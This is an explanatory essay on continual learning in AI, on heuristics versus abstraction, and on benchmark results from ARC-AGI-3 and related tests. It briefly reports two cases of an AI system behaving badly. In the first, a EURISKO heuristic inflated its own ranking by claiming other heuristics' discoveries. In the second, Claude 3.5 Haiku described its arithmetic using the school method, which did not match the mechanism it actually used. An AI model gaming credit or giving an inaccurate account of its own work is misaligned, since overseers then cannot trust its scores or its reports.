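x is the task, y is what the student has written so far and c is the session history, which only the teacher has. KL measures how much the two sets of predictions differ, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the attempt.

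Patel likes this method because it needs no program to check the final result, and because every token provides some information, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give only one reward for a whole attempt. It also changes the weights only where the history made a difference, which should limit forgetting. But the student can't learn anything that the teacher failed to work out during the session.

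The amount of data is a harder problem. Patel says the systems that have successfully learned from their users so far all learn one thing from a huge number of people. For example, the code editor Cursor has a model that learns to predict a programmer's next edit from more than 400 million requests a day. One person's week at work provides far less data.

Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, gets around this by generating training data. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including one in which Brazil wins the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could already know the facts. They used one language model to turn these facts into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, then trained another model on the results. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79.07% of questions correctly, compared with 53.73% with one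 of the best earlier methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 73.67%, compared with 63.32%. The models were especially good at questions that required connecting several events, but they sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking those up still worked better.

This result suggests that weights and notes are good for different things, as memory and notes are for people. An engineer understands how bridges carry loads but looks up the strength of a particular steel.

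The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities let a model change its weights directly. They gave the model access to its 27 billion weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems and a place to run code, but no training tools. It could test itself up to 20 times before submitting a change or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three changes, and the best raised its score on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no change or made changes that broke them.

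That is remarkable, but it isn't yet learning on the job, because each session started from the original weights and the improvements never accumulated. In a related experiment, GPT-6 Astra repaired a much smaller model, but this too involved finding a flaw more than gaining experience. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks this ability probably appeared only because Astra had trained on records of people doing similar experiments.

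Richard Sutton is more optimistic about learning by updating weights. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units in the network. The algorithm has worked well against a related problem, in which networks that train for a long time become unable to learn anything new, but staying able to learn is not the same as keeping old skills.

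### Measuring what experience adds

A system that does well on its fortieth task may have learned from the first 39, or it may have been good at such tasks all along. To tell these apart, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) ran every system twice, once letting it keep its experience from earlier problems and once making it start each problem afresh.

They express the difference as a normalised gain:

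gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

r_with is the average reward with experience, r_without is the average reward without it, and r_max is the highest possible. Suppose a system scores 0.3 without memory and 0.5 with it, and the maximum is 1. It has improved by 0.2 when it could have improved by 0.7, so its gain is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

The benchmark has 301 problems in six domains. The problems within each domain share a hidden structure that the system isn't told about, and something changes partway through. In the database task, for instance, prices for electronics are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The system gets up to 15 trial queries per question and is rewarded for using fewer, so remembering such quirks helps. After question 20, a simulated migration renames a table and moves some of the data, so part of what the system learned is no longer correct.

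The best system was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. The last column of this table gives its gain, calculated from the totals for each task.

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Which shop's figures it sees | 71% |
| Query a database | 40 | Odd names, units and layouts | A migration halfway through | 25% |
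| Monitor radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | More transmitters become active | 24% |
| Fix software bugs | 19 | Where the main code and tests are | A switch to a second project | 23% |
| Predict survival from a fictional disease | 20 | What drives survival across five studies | Each study records different things | 7% |
| Play poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent, four times | 3% |

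The average is 25.4%, but it depends heavily on the sales task. For the other five it is only about 16%.

A gain of 100% isn't a realistic target, though. In the database task, it would mean answering every question correctly without a trial query, including the first question about an unfamiliar database, which nobody could do. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the live leaderboard, mentions work on measuring how people do on some of the tasks. Until those results exist, it is hard to tell how far a 25% gain falls below what a person would achieve.

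Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history in context beats systems designed to manage memory. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model on which they tried the most kinds of memory, the comparison is less clear. The leaderboard's figures from late November 2026 also differ from those in the paper:

| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost per run |
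|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex, which condenses a long history | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE, which keeps a "playbook" | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Mem0 ties with plain context in the paper and is ahead on the leaderboard, so the general conclusion seems too strong. But it is fair to say that elaborate memory systems don't reliably beat the simplest option, and spending more doesn't help much.

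Memory can also make a model perform worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker stakes) when it played each of 120 hands with no memory of the others, but only 115 big blinds when it had a notepad.

Two of the failures that Asawa and colleagues describe show how this happens. In the sales task, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. A year later it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast growth from 321 to 580. It was overreacting to the latest result and ignoring the long-run trend. In the disease task, an agent had already seen studies that covered the variables missing from its current one, but it didn't use them. It dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as irrelevant and gave them all the same numbers.

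How much memory helps depends partly on how the tester arranges the tasks. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that solutions, evidence or ways of working from early tasks would be useful later. It found that the ordinary sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, and that memory often helped little there or even made results worse. The connected sequences showed the differences much more clearly. Real jobs are probably somewhere in between. Much of what an accountant learns from one client applies to the next, but some of it is misleading.

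### Have newer models improved?

The leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November, with no model released after April 2026. Two autumn studies tested newer models on other tasks.

*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 ladders of five connected assignments each, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one ladder, an engineer maintains an old computer chip design, and later assignments require the list of bug fixes from the first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders.

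We can't tell from these scores how much the agents learned, because the study did not include a run with memory erased. Half of the 17 systems passed the first assignment at least 62.5% of the time, and the median rate for finishing all five was 8.3%. An agent that learned nothing and had a 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five about 9.5% of the time. Later assignments have longer checklists, which may mask some learning, but the figures show no obvious sign of it.

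*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory of earlier problems. Five agents, including Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, had half an hour for each of a series of small machine-learning research problems. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory were ahead by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with memory than without it.

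Experience saved these agents time but did not make them noticeably better researchers. Much of the early lead of agents with memory came from producing a working solution sooner, since an agent scored zero until it had one. Memory got the Chinese model Kimi K3 to that stage 9.2 minutes sooner. But it hardly improved the first solutions of the strongest models, with Opus 5 scoring 1.3 points higher and GPT-5.6-Sol 1.0 point lower.

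One possible reason is that the agents could run as many experiments as they liked within the half hour, which most jobs don't allow. An agent that had forgotten a useful trick could therefore rediscover it before the deadline.

### Work that nobody can replay

Patel thinks the ability to retry tasks explains much of where AI has advanced. A program has to be able to check the result, and a developer also has to be able to restart the task from exactly the same point thousands of times, which Patel calls being "grindable".

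Coding is ideal for training agents by trial and error, because a developer can make a thousand copies of an unfinished program, let an agent work on each copy, and see which attempts pass the tests. Since the copies are identical, any difference in the results comes from what the agents did. Online shopping is just as easy to check, because an order either goes through or doesn't, but Amazon would quickly block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why AI has been slower to master ordinary computer use than coding.

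Developers can build copies of websites and programs for AI to practice computer use on, and AI that codes well can help build them. Patel expects rapid progress once AI helps in this way. Practice is harder to arrange for starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election with a different speech to see whether the speech mattered. A person has to learn from a few campaigns, but a model that needs thousands of attempts to learn each skill cannot get that many.

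Patel compares today's models to genius graduate students who have never been allowed to take an internship. By his estimate, companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve customers, and none of that work improves the model, even though real jobs would reveal its mistakes.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that learning at work is valuable but doubts that people do it in a fundamentally different way from AI. He thinks people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is much like reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. In 2025, he also thought that ordinary mistakes and confusion held AI back on many useful tasks more than a failure to learn did. The later results from Qin and colleagues fit this view fairly well.

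Patel's argument also has a gap, because a model needs thousands of attempts to learn through its weights but far fewer to learn in context. In the sales task, the system received each year's figures once and could not go back and try a different forecast, yet experience helped it most on this task. It is still unclear whether practice on tasks that can be replayed makes a model good at learning from tasks that can't.

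### Could long contexts be enough?

Patel fairly presents, then argues against, the view that a long enough context window would let a model learn on the job. On this view, if a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model only needs a context window that holds six months of work. Its slow learning in training wouldn't matter, as long as it learned quickly within a session and the session could last long enough.

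Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that scaling up today's systems will be enough to make their continual learning indistinguishable from that of people.

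Better notes could help a model do more with a limited context window. The essay *When Memories Get Good* points out that newer models already use notes more successfully, and that companies have a strong reason to train this ability because models also have to summarise their own work when the window fills up. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, a machine may be able to do the same work as a brain without learning as a brain does.

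Patel mainly objects that storing more detail is different from understanding. People forget most of what happens at work and keep a few general lessons, and he thinks this compression is what lets them apply the lessons elsewhere. He also cites Amodei's explanation for why models get worse when their context is very long, which is that a developer may train a model on short contexts and then let customers use longer ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, and asks why skills should then carry over from office exercises to building a business.

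Amodei's remark supports the other side just as well. If the only problem is that the training contexts were too short, developers can train on longer ones. That is expensive, since a month-long task is slow to practise even once, but it doesn't require a new idea.

A long trial in one real job would help to settle this. Someone could put the same model in charge of, say, purchasing for a small chain of shops for six months, in four versions:

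- one that starts afresh every morning,
- one that keeps its entire history in context,
- one that writes notes,
- one whose weights change every night.

A new hire would do the same job alongside the AI systems. If the versions with fixed weights improved for a few weeks and then levelled off while the person kept improving, that would be strong evidence for Patel's view. If they kept up with the person, changing the weights would look unnecessary, at least for that kind of work. The version with changing weights would also need regular tests on unrelated skills, to check whether it was forgetting them.

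No existing benchmark comes close to testing this. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench is 120 hands of poker, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes a model's weights. The existing tests are evidence against Douglas's prediction for 2026, since even the best agents made few lasting gains. They are weaker evidence about what a context window covering several months could do.

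Patel expects a mixture. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work with someone for a week within one context window and receive a thumbs up or down at the end. After a thumbs up, the system would transfer what it had learned into the base model's weights, perhaps by self-distillation, and every other user would benefit. He does not expect this to arrive as a single breakthrough. In an earlier essay, he compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving since.

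## Does intelligence rest on heuristics or on abstraction?

A lesson from one job helps with the next only if the learner can tell what the two jobs have in common. The fourth argument that AI is far from human-like general intelligence is that AI systems are bad at this, and pick up heuristics, or rules of thumb, where people form abstractions. But people also rely on heuristics all the time, and any machine would have to as well.

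### Why every limited mind needs heuristics

Suppose a driver wants the shortest route through 20 towns. There are 20 choices for the first stop, 19 for the second and so on, which makes 20 × 19 × … × 1, or about 2.4 billion billion possible orders. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years. With 25 towns it would need almost 500 million years.

A simple heuristic is to drive to the nearest unvisited town each time. For 20 towns, this takes only 210 distance comparisons. On large random maps, the resulting route is typically about 25% longer than the shortest one, so the driver uses some extra petrol but avoids a long search for the best route.

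Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, argued in 1976 that solving a problem generally means generating possible solutions, testing them, and using heuristics to choose what to try next. If every step offers B options and a solution takes D steps, there are Bᴰ possible paths. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines of play. Grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred. They recognise perhaps 50,000 patterns of pieces, and each pattern brings a sensible move to mind. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of searching is a poor measure of intelligence, since an intelligent player knows enough to avoid most of it.

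Heuristics save effort, and they can also be more accurate than a fuller analysis, as the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009. In one of their examples, some managers assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for about nine months is gone for good. Other researchers had compared such rules with a statistical model that used each customer's buying history. For a clothing retailer, the rule was right about 83% of customers and the model about 75%. For an airline, the figures were 77% and 74%, and for an online CD shop the two were equally accurate.

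The explanation is a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average. Variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another, and noise is the part of the outcome that nobody can predict. A fixed nine-month rule has some bias but almost no variance. A flexible model has less bias, but with little data it also fits accidental patterns, so its variance is high. With more data, the flexible model becomes as accurate as the rule.

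So heuristics are most useful to learners with little experience, and critics of today's AI want machines to learn from little experience. But a heuristic only works in the right circumstances. A car dealer who wrote off every customer who hadn't bought anything for nine months would soon have none left. The dealer needs something other than the heuristic to recognize that it doesn't apply to cars.

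### Programs that invented their own heuristics

If heuristics are so useful, a program that could discover new ones might keep getting better by itself. Douglas Lenat tried this in the 1970s with a program called AM (Automated Mathematician). It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 heuristics, such as "look at extreme cases". From these it reached numbers and multiplication, and it found primes by looking for numbers with very few divisors. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but then it stopped producing interesting results.

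Lenat thought AM had stalled because heuristics about sets were a poor guide to numbers, so he designed his next program, EURISKO, to change its heuristics as well. It designed fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, although Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit. One of its heuristics rose in the rankings by adding its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

EURISKO stalled too. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown offered a better explanation. AM made new concepts by slightly changing short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Once the definitions grew longer, nearly every change produced nonsense. Much of AM's apparent creativity had come from Lenat's choice of Lisp, and the program had no way to find a better language when Lisp stopped working.

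### What abstraction adds

Newell and Simon gave an example of how a better way of looking at a problem can make it much easier to solve. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, since even the full board has almost 13 million coverings. But each domino covers one black square and one white one, and opposite corners have the same colour. The cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover it. Ignoring everything about the board except its colours therefore removes the need to search. Newell and Simon admitted that nobody knew how a program might come up with such a view by itself.

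The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks this ability, which he calls analogy, is the core of thought. With Melanie Mitchell, he built a program called Copycat that solved puzzles about strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. That rule fails for *xyz*, since nothing comes after *z*. One elegant answer is *wyz*, which treats *xyz* as a mirror image of *abc*. Read backwards from *z*, the string ends in *x*, so *x* is the letter that changes, and it moves one step back in the alphabet to *w*.

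Chollet designed puzzles to test for abstraction. Each puzzle typically shows three to five pairs of coloured grids (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*). The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it exactly to a new grid. The puzzles assume only core knowledge, such as counting and simple geometry.

Heuristics and abstraction are more compatible than the debate implies. The pattern a chess master recognizes is an abstraction, because it ignores most of the pieces, and the move it brings to mind is a heuristic. The player uses the abstraction to choose a heuristic that suits a position nobody has seen before. Similarly, a manager who thinks about how often people need a product can work out a sensible cut-off for cars. AI systems have plenty of heuristics, so it matters more whether they can determine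 where each one applies.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test case because it has an exact method that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models of the time answered problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer immediately after the equals sign, without writing out any steps.

To find which components mattered, the researchers ran a model on one arithmetic problem and replaced a single component's output with its output on a different problem. If the answer changed a lot, the component was important. In the layers of Llama 3 8B that produce the answer, only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, accounted for most of the effect on the answer. Each of these units responded to some pattern in the numbers. One, for example, became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between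 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

Together, such rules can narrow down the answer, though none gives it alone. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 160, and a third favours answers that end in 8. The only number that all three favour is 158, the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to a rule of this kind. When they switched off the units for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less. They called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

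Anthropic's researchers found something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the answer was about 92. Another had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the standard school method of carrying the one.

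However, the model also used the memorised fact when the text involved an addition without stating it, for example to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Because the fact works in such different settings, it is already a small abstraction.

Both studies looked at answers that models gave in one step, without writing out their work. Newer models can write out each column or run a program. Small transformers can also learn an exact method for addition, which researchers have verified in one case. So this evidence is about what older models learned from pretraining, and it doesn't set a limit on what a neural network can learn.

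### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would go next. Newton found a law that explained why, and it also covered tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would get from predictions to a law like Newton's. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, out of a maximum of 1), even in systems that were not in its training data.

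The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had been using something like this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples. But its predictions of the force were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them in five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. In one, the force depended on the sine of a sum that included the distance. Another left the distance out altogether. When a simple method had the true masses and positions to work with, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

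An experiment with the board game Othello helps explain what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took models that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the right legal moves, so the models had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict a move.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the large language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most results were poor, though all three models could surely have recited Newton's law. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, which would have made the task hard for many physics students too.

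Part of the original failure came from the experiment's design. The transformer read each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in this encoding showed that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. The model had to learn the layout of space from scratch, and did so only roughly. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) represented coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the model would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see and measured how well they could read different quantities from its internal activity.

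| Past positions the model can see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws explain the difference. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, which is the force on it divided by its mass. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration to get the bend right, while a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue along it, which also gave more accurate long-range predictions.

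A transformer can therefore represent gravity, but in this case people chose the two-position limit because they knew it suited Newton's laws. Every orbit also had the same central mass. In the earlier data the stars' masses varied tenfold, and a star's mass can't be worked out from two positions. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether their model could apply its representation of force to a new task.

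An ellipse is also an abstraction, since a few numbers describe any orbit of this kind, but it applies to fewer cases than Newton's law. The model that learned ellipses learned the abstraction best suited to its training, and nothing in that training favored a more general one.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also solve puzzles like Chollet's with a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend. ConceptARC is a set of 480 such puzzles about simple ideas, such as inside and outside, that most people find easy. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 25%. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 solved 77% on its first attempt, while people solved 73% on theirs.

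In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state the rule behind each answer, and compared these rules with ones that people had written. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test.

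About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models got grids of digits, which make numerical tricks easier. When o3 got pictures, its score instead understated what it had grasped, because it stated the intended rule for 40% of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%.

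To test the reliance on digits directly, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became "!" and 1 became "?", and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% to 65% on Chollet's original puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set. Someone who understands a rule about red squares should be able to apply it whichever character stands for red. Still, the model kept most of its ability on the original puzzles, and some of the loss may have come from how it splits unusual symbols into tokens.

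By early 2026 the best systems had passed 96% on the original set. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether newer models could put a rule to other uses. For each puzzle, a model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule,
- judge which of five new examples follow it,
- invent an example,
- repair a faulty example,
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one.

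The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the normal way, but managed all five uses for only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they managed all five uses for 1% to 8%.

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five parts of the test. A model with a 90% chance of passing each part would pass all five 59% of the time if the chances were independent. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and nobody measured how often people pass all five.

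One comparison suggests that the models' main problem was unreliability. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials that tried each of the five uses once, and in 20.2% of trials that tried a single use five times. Most of the failures would therefore have shown up without changing the use.

*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another part wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each part took place in a new session and the model couldn't see its program. The mismatch may only reflect inconsistency between separate attempts at the same puzzle.

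A larger study in November 2026, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), measured this kind of partial understanding more precisely by testing open-weight models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved all ten grids for 23% of the puzzles and at least one for 93%. It would have solved all ten for 63% of the puzzles if it had understood each rule either fully or not at all, and for about 1% if it had an independent 63% chance on every grid. It therefore seems to have partly understood many of the rules.

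More examples can turn a partial rule into a full one. Mondorf and colleagues trained a tiny network, with 18 million weights, only on the puzzles. It fully solved 2% of them when given three examples of each, and 58% when given 24. Nikankin's arithmetic models were presumably trained on far more than 24 sums, so more data doesn't always have this effect, at least when a model is also learning thousands of other things.

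The same study found signs of abstraction inside the models. The researchers compared Qwen's internal activity across puzzles after it had read each puzzle's examples. Two puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, usually produced more similar activity than two that didn't, even when their rules and layouts differed. This held in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, and in 72% when the puzzles also had to look alike. Nobody has yet shown that the model uses these groupings to find its answers.

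### Do shortcuts rule out general intelligence?

People have skills that look a lot like the orbit model's. To catch a high ball, a fielder can watch it and run so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This takes them roughly to where the ball will land, and they need no idea of gravity to do it. Gigerenzer and Brighton use this as an example of a good heuristic. In 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and two colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew it continuing to curve, although it would go straight.

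Nobody concludes from this that the students lacked general intelligence. They could learn the correct physics when a teacher showed them where their intuition failed. So a system's use of shortcuts in some skill is weak evidence of how general it is. What it does when a shortcut stops working matters more.

A large set of memorised rules can also amount to an abstraction. There are only 100 pairs of single digits, so a table with 100 entries gives the last digit of every addition. Applied column by column with a rule for carrying, the table becomes the method that children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length. A rule about answers between 150 and 180, however, is useless for a sum with twenty digits. The two approaches could get identical scores on small sums and differ only on longer ones.

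This is why tests that change the conditions are more informative than inspecting the mechanism. A model that had only memorised digit patterns would have failed when symbols replaced the digits, but GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its score on the easier puzzles and two thirds on the harder ones. The orbit model, by contrast, failed almost completely when it had to predict forces. The evidence fits systems that have real abstractions, though often narrower and less reliable than people's. All the models in these tests are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

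Unreliable rules do less harm when something can check the results. In Newell and Simon's scheme, a poor heuristic only wastes time, because the test rejects bad solutions. An AI system that writes proofs can make thousands of wrong guesses as long as a proof checker catches them. But a manager who applies the nine-month rule to the wrong business may not discover the mistake until its customers have left.

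AI faces a harder problem when none of its stored rules fit and it is given no examples. It then has to work out which features matter, as GPT-6 Astra seems to do when it writes symbolic notes about an unfamiliar game.

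## Can AI work out an unfamiliar environment without instructions?

The best AI models can now learn a small, unfamiliar game without instructions, and they usually need fewer moves than people do. In March 2026, none of them could. Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third in ARC Prize's series of tests.

The first two tests consist of grid puzzles of the kind Chollet designed. ARC Prize's technical paper on the newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes slow early progress on them. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search, and for years making language models larger barely helped. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before it answers. ARC-AGI-2 was released in March 2025, and its puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. The best entry in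 that year's contest solved 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

Training on similar puzzles may explain some of these gains. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, check its solutions with a program and train it on the correct ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the puzzles' digits to colours, although the prompt didn't say which digit stood for which colour.

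### Games without rules or goals

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. ARC Prize published 25 and keeps the rest hidden. It deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, and nothing changes until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square.

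ARC Prize's original prompt for the models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It didn't include the rules or a definition of winning. A player has to try things and watch what happens, and it knows it has finished a level when the next one begins.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions like green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To rule out luck, the designers checked that a program making a million random moves would not get through any level after the first.

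### How people set the standard

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play in 90-minute sessions, with one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two people finished.

This is the basis for the line "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Humans can finish every game, but a typical person doesn't finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, and only 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

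The score depends on action efficiency, which means how few moves a player needs to finish a level on first meeting it. Only moves in the game count, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level, h is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, and a is the number the AI needed. The AI's score for the level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Suppose the median person needed 20 moves and the AI needed 25. The AI would score (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%. If it needed 40 moves, it would score only 25%. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that tries everything until something works scores poorly. ARC Prize also stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of moves.

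Later levels count for more, because they require a better understanding of the game. The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average in which the first level has weight 1, the second weight 2 and so on:

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. An AI that matches the median person on the first two levels, scores 64% on the third and gets stuck on the fourth has a score of (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.64)/21, or about 23%. The most it could have scored for finishing three levels is 6/21, or 29%, however fast it was. The overall result is the average across all games.

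ARC Prize changed its human standard, h, soon after launch. It originally based h on the second-best of about ten players and capped the score for each level at 100%. But one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result, so ARC Prize switched to the median in April 2026. It also raised the cap to 115%, so that excellent play on other levels could make up for one slow level. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

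Even the median is a demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. An AI that scores 100% is therefore well ahead of an ordinary person.

### From below 1% to almost 100%

Scores on the hidden games rose from almost zero to the maximum within eight months. The figures below come from ARC Prize, except for the standard scores of the last three models, which come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

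| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | Below 1% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
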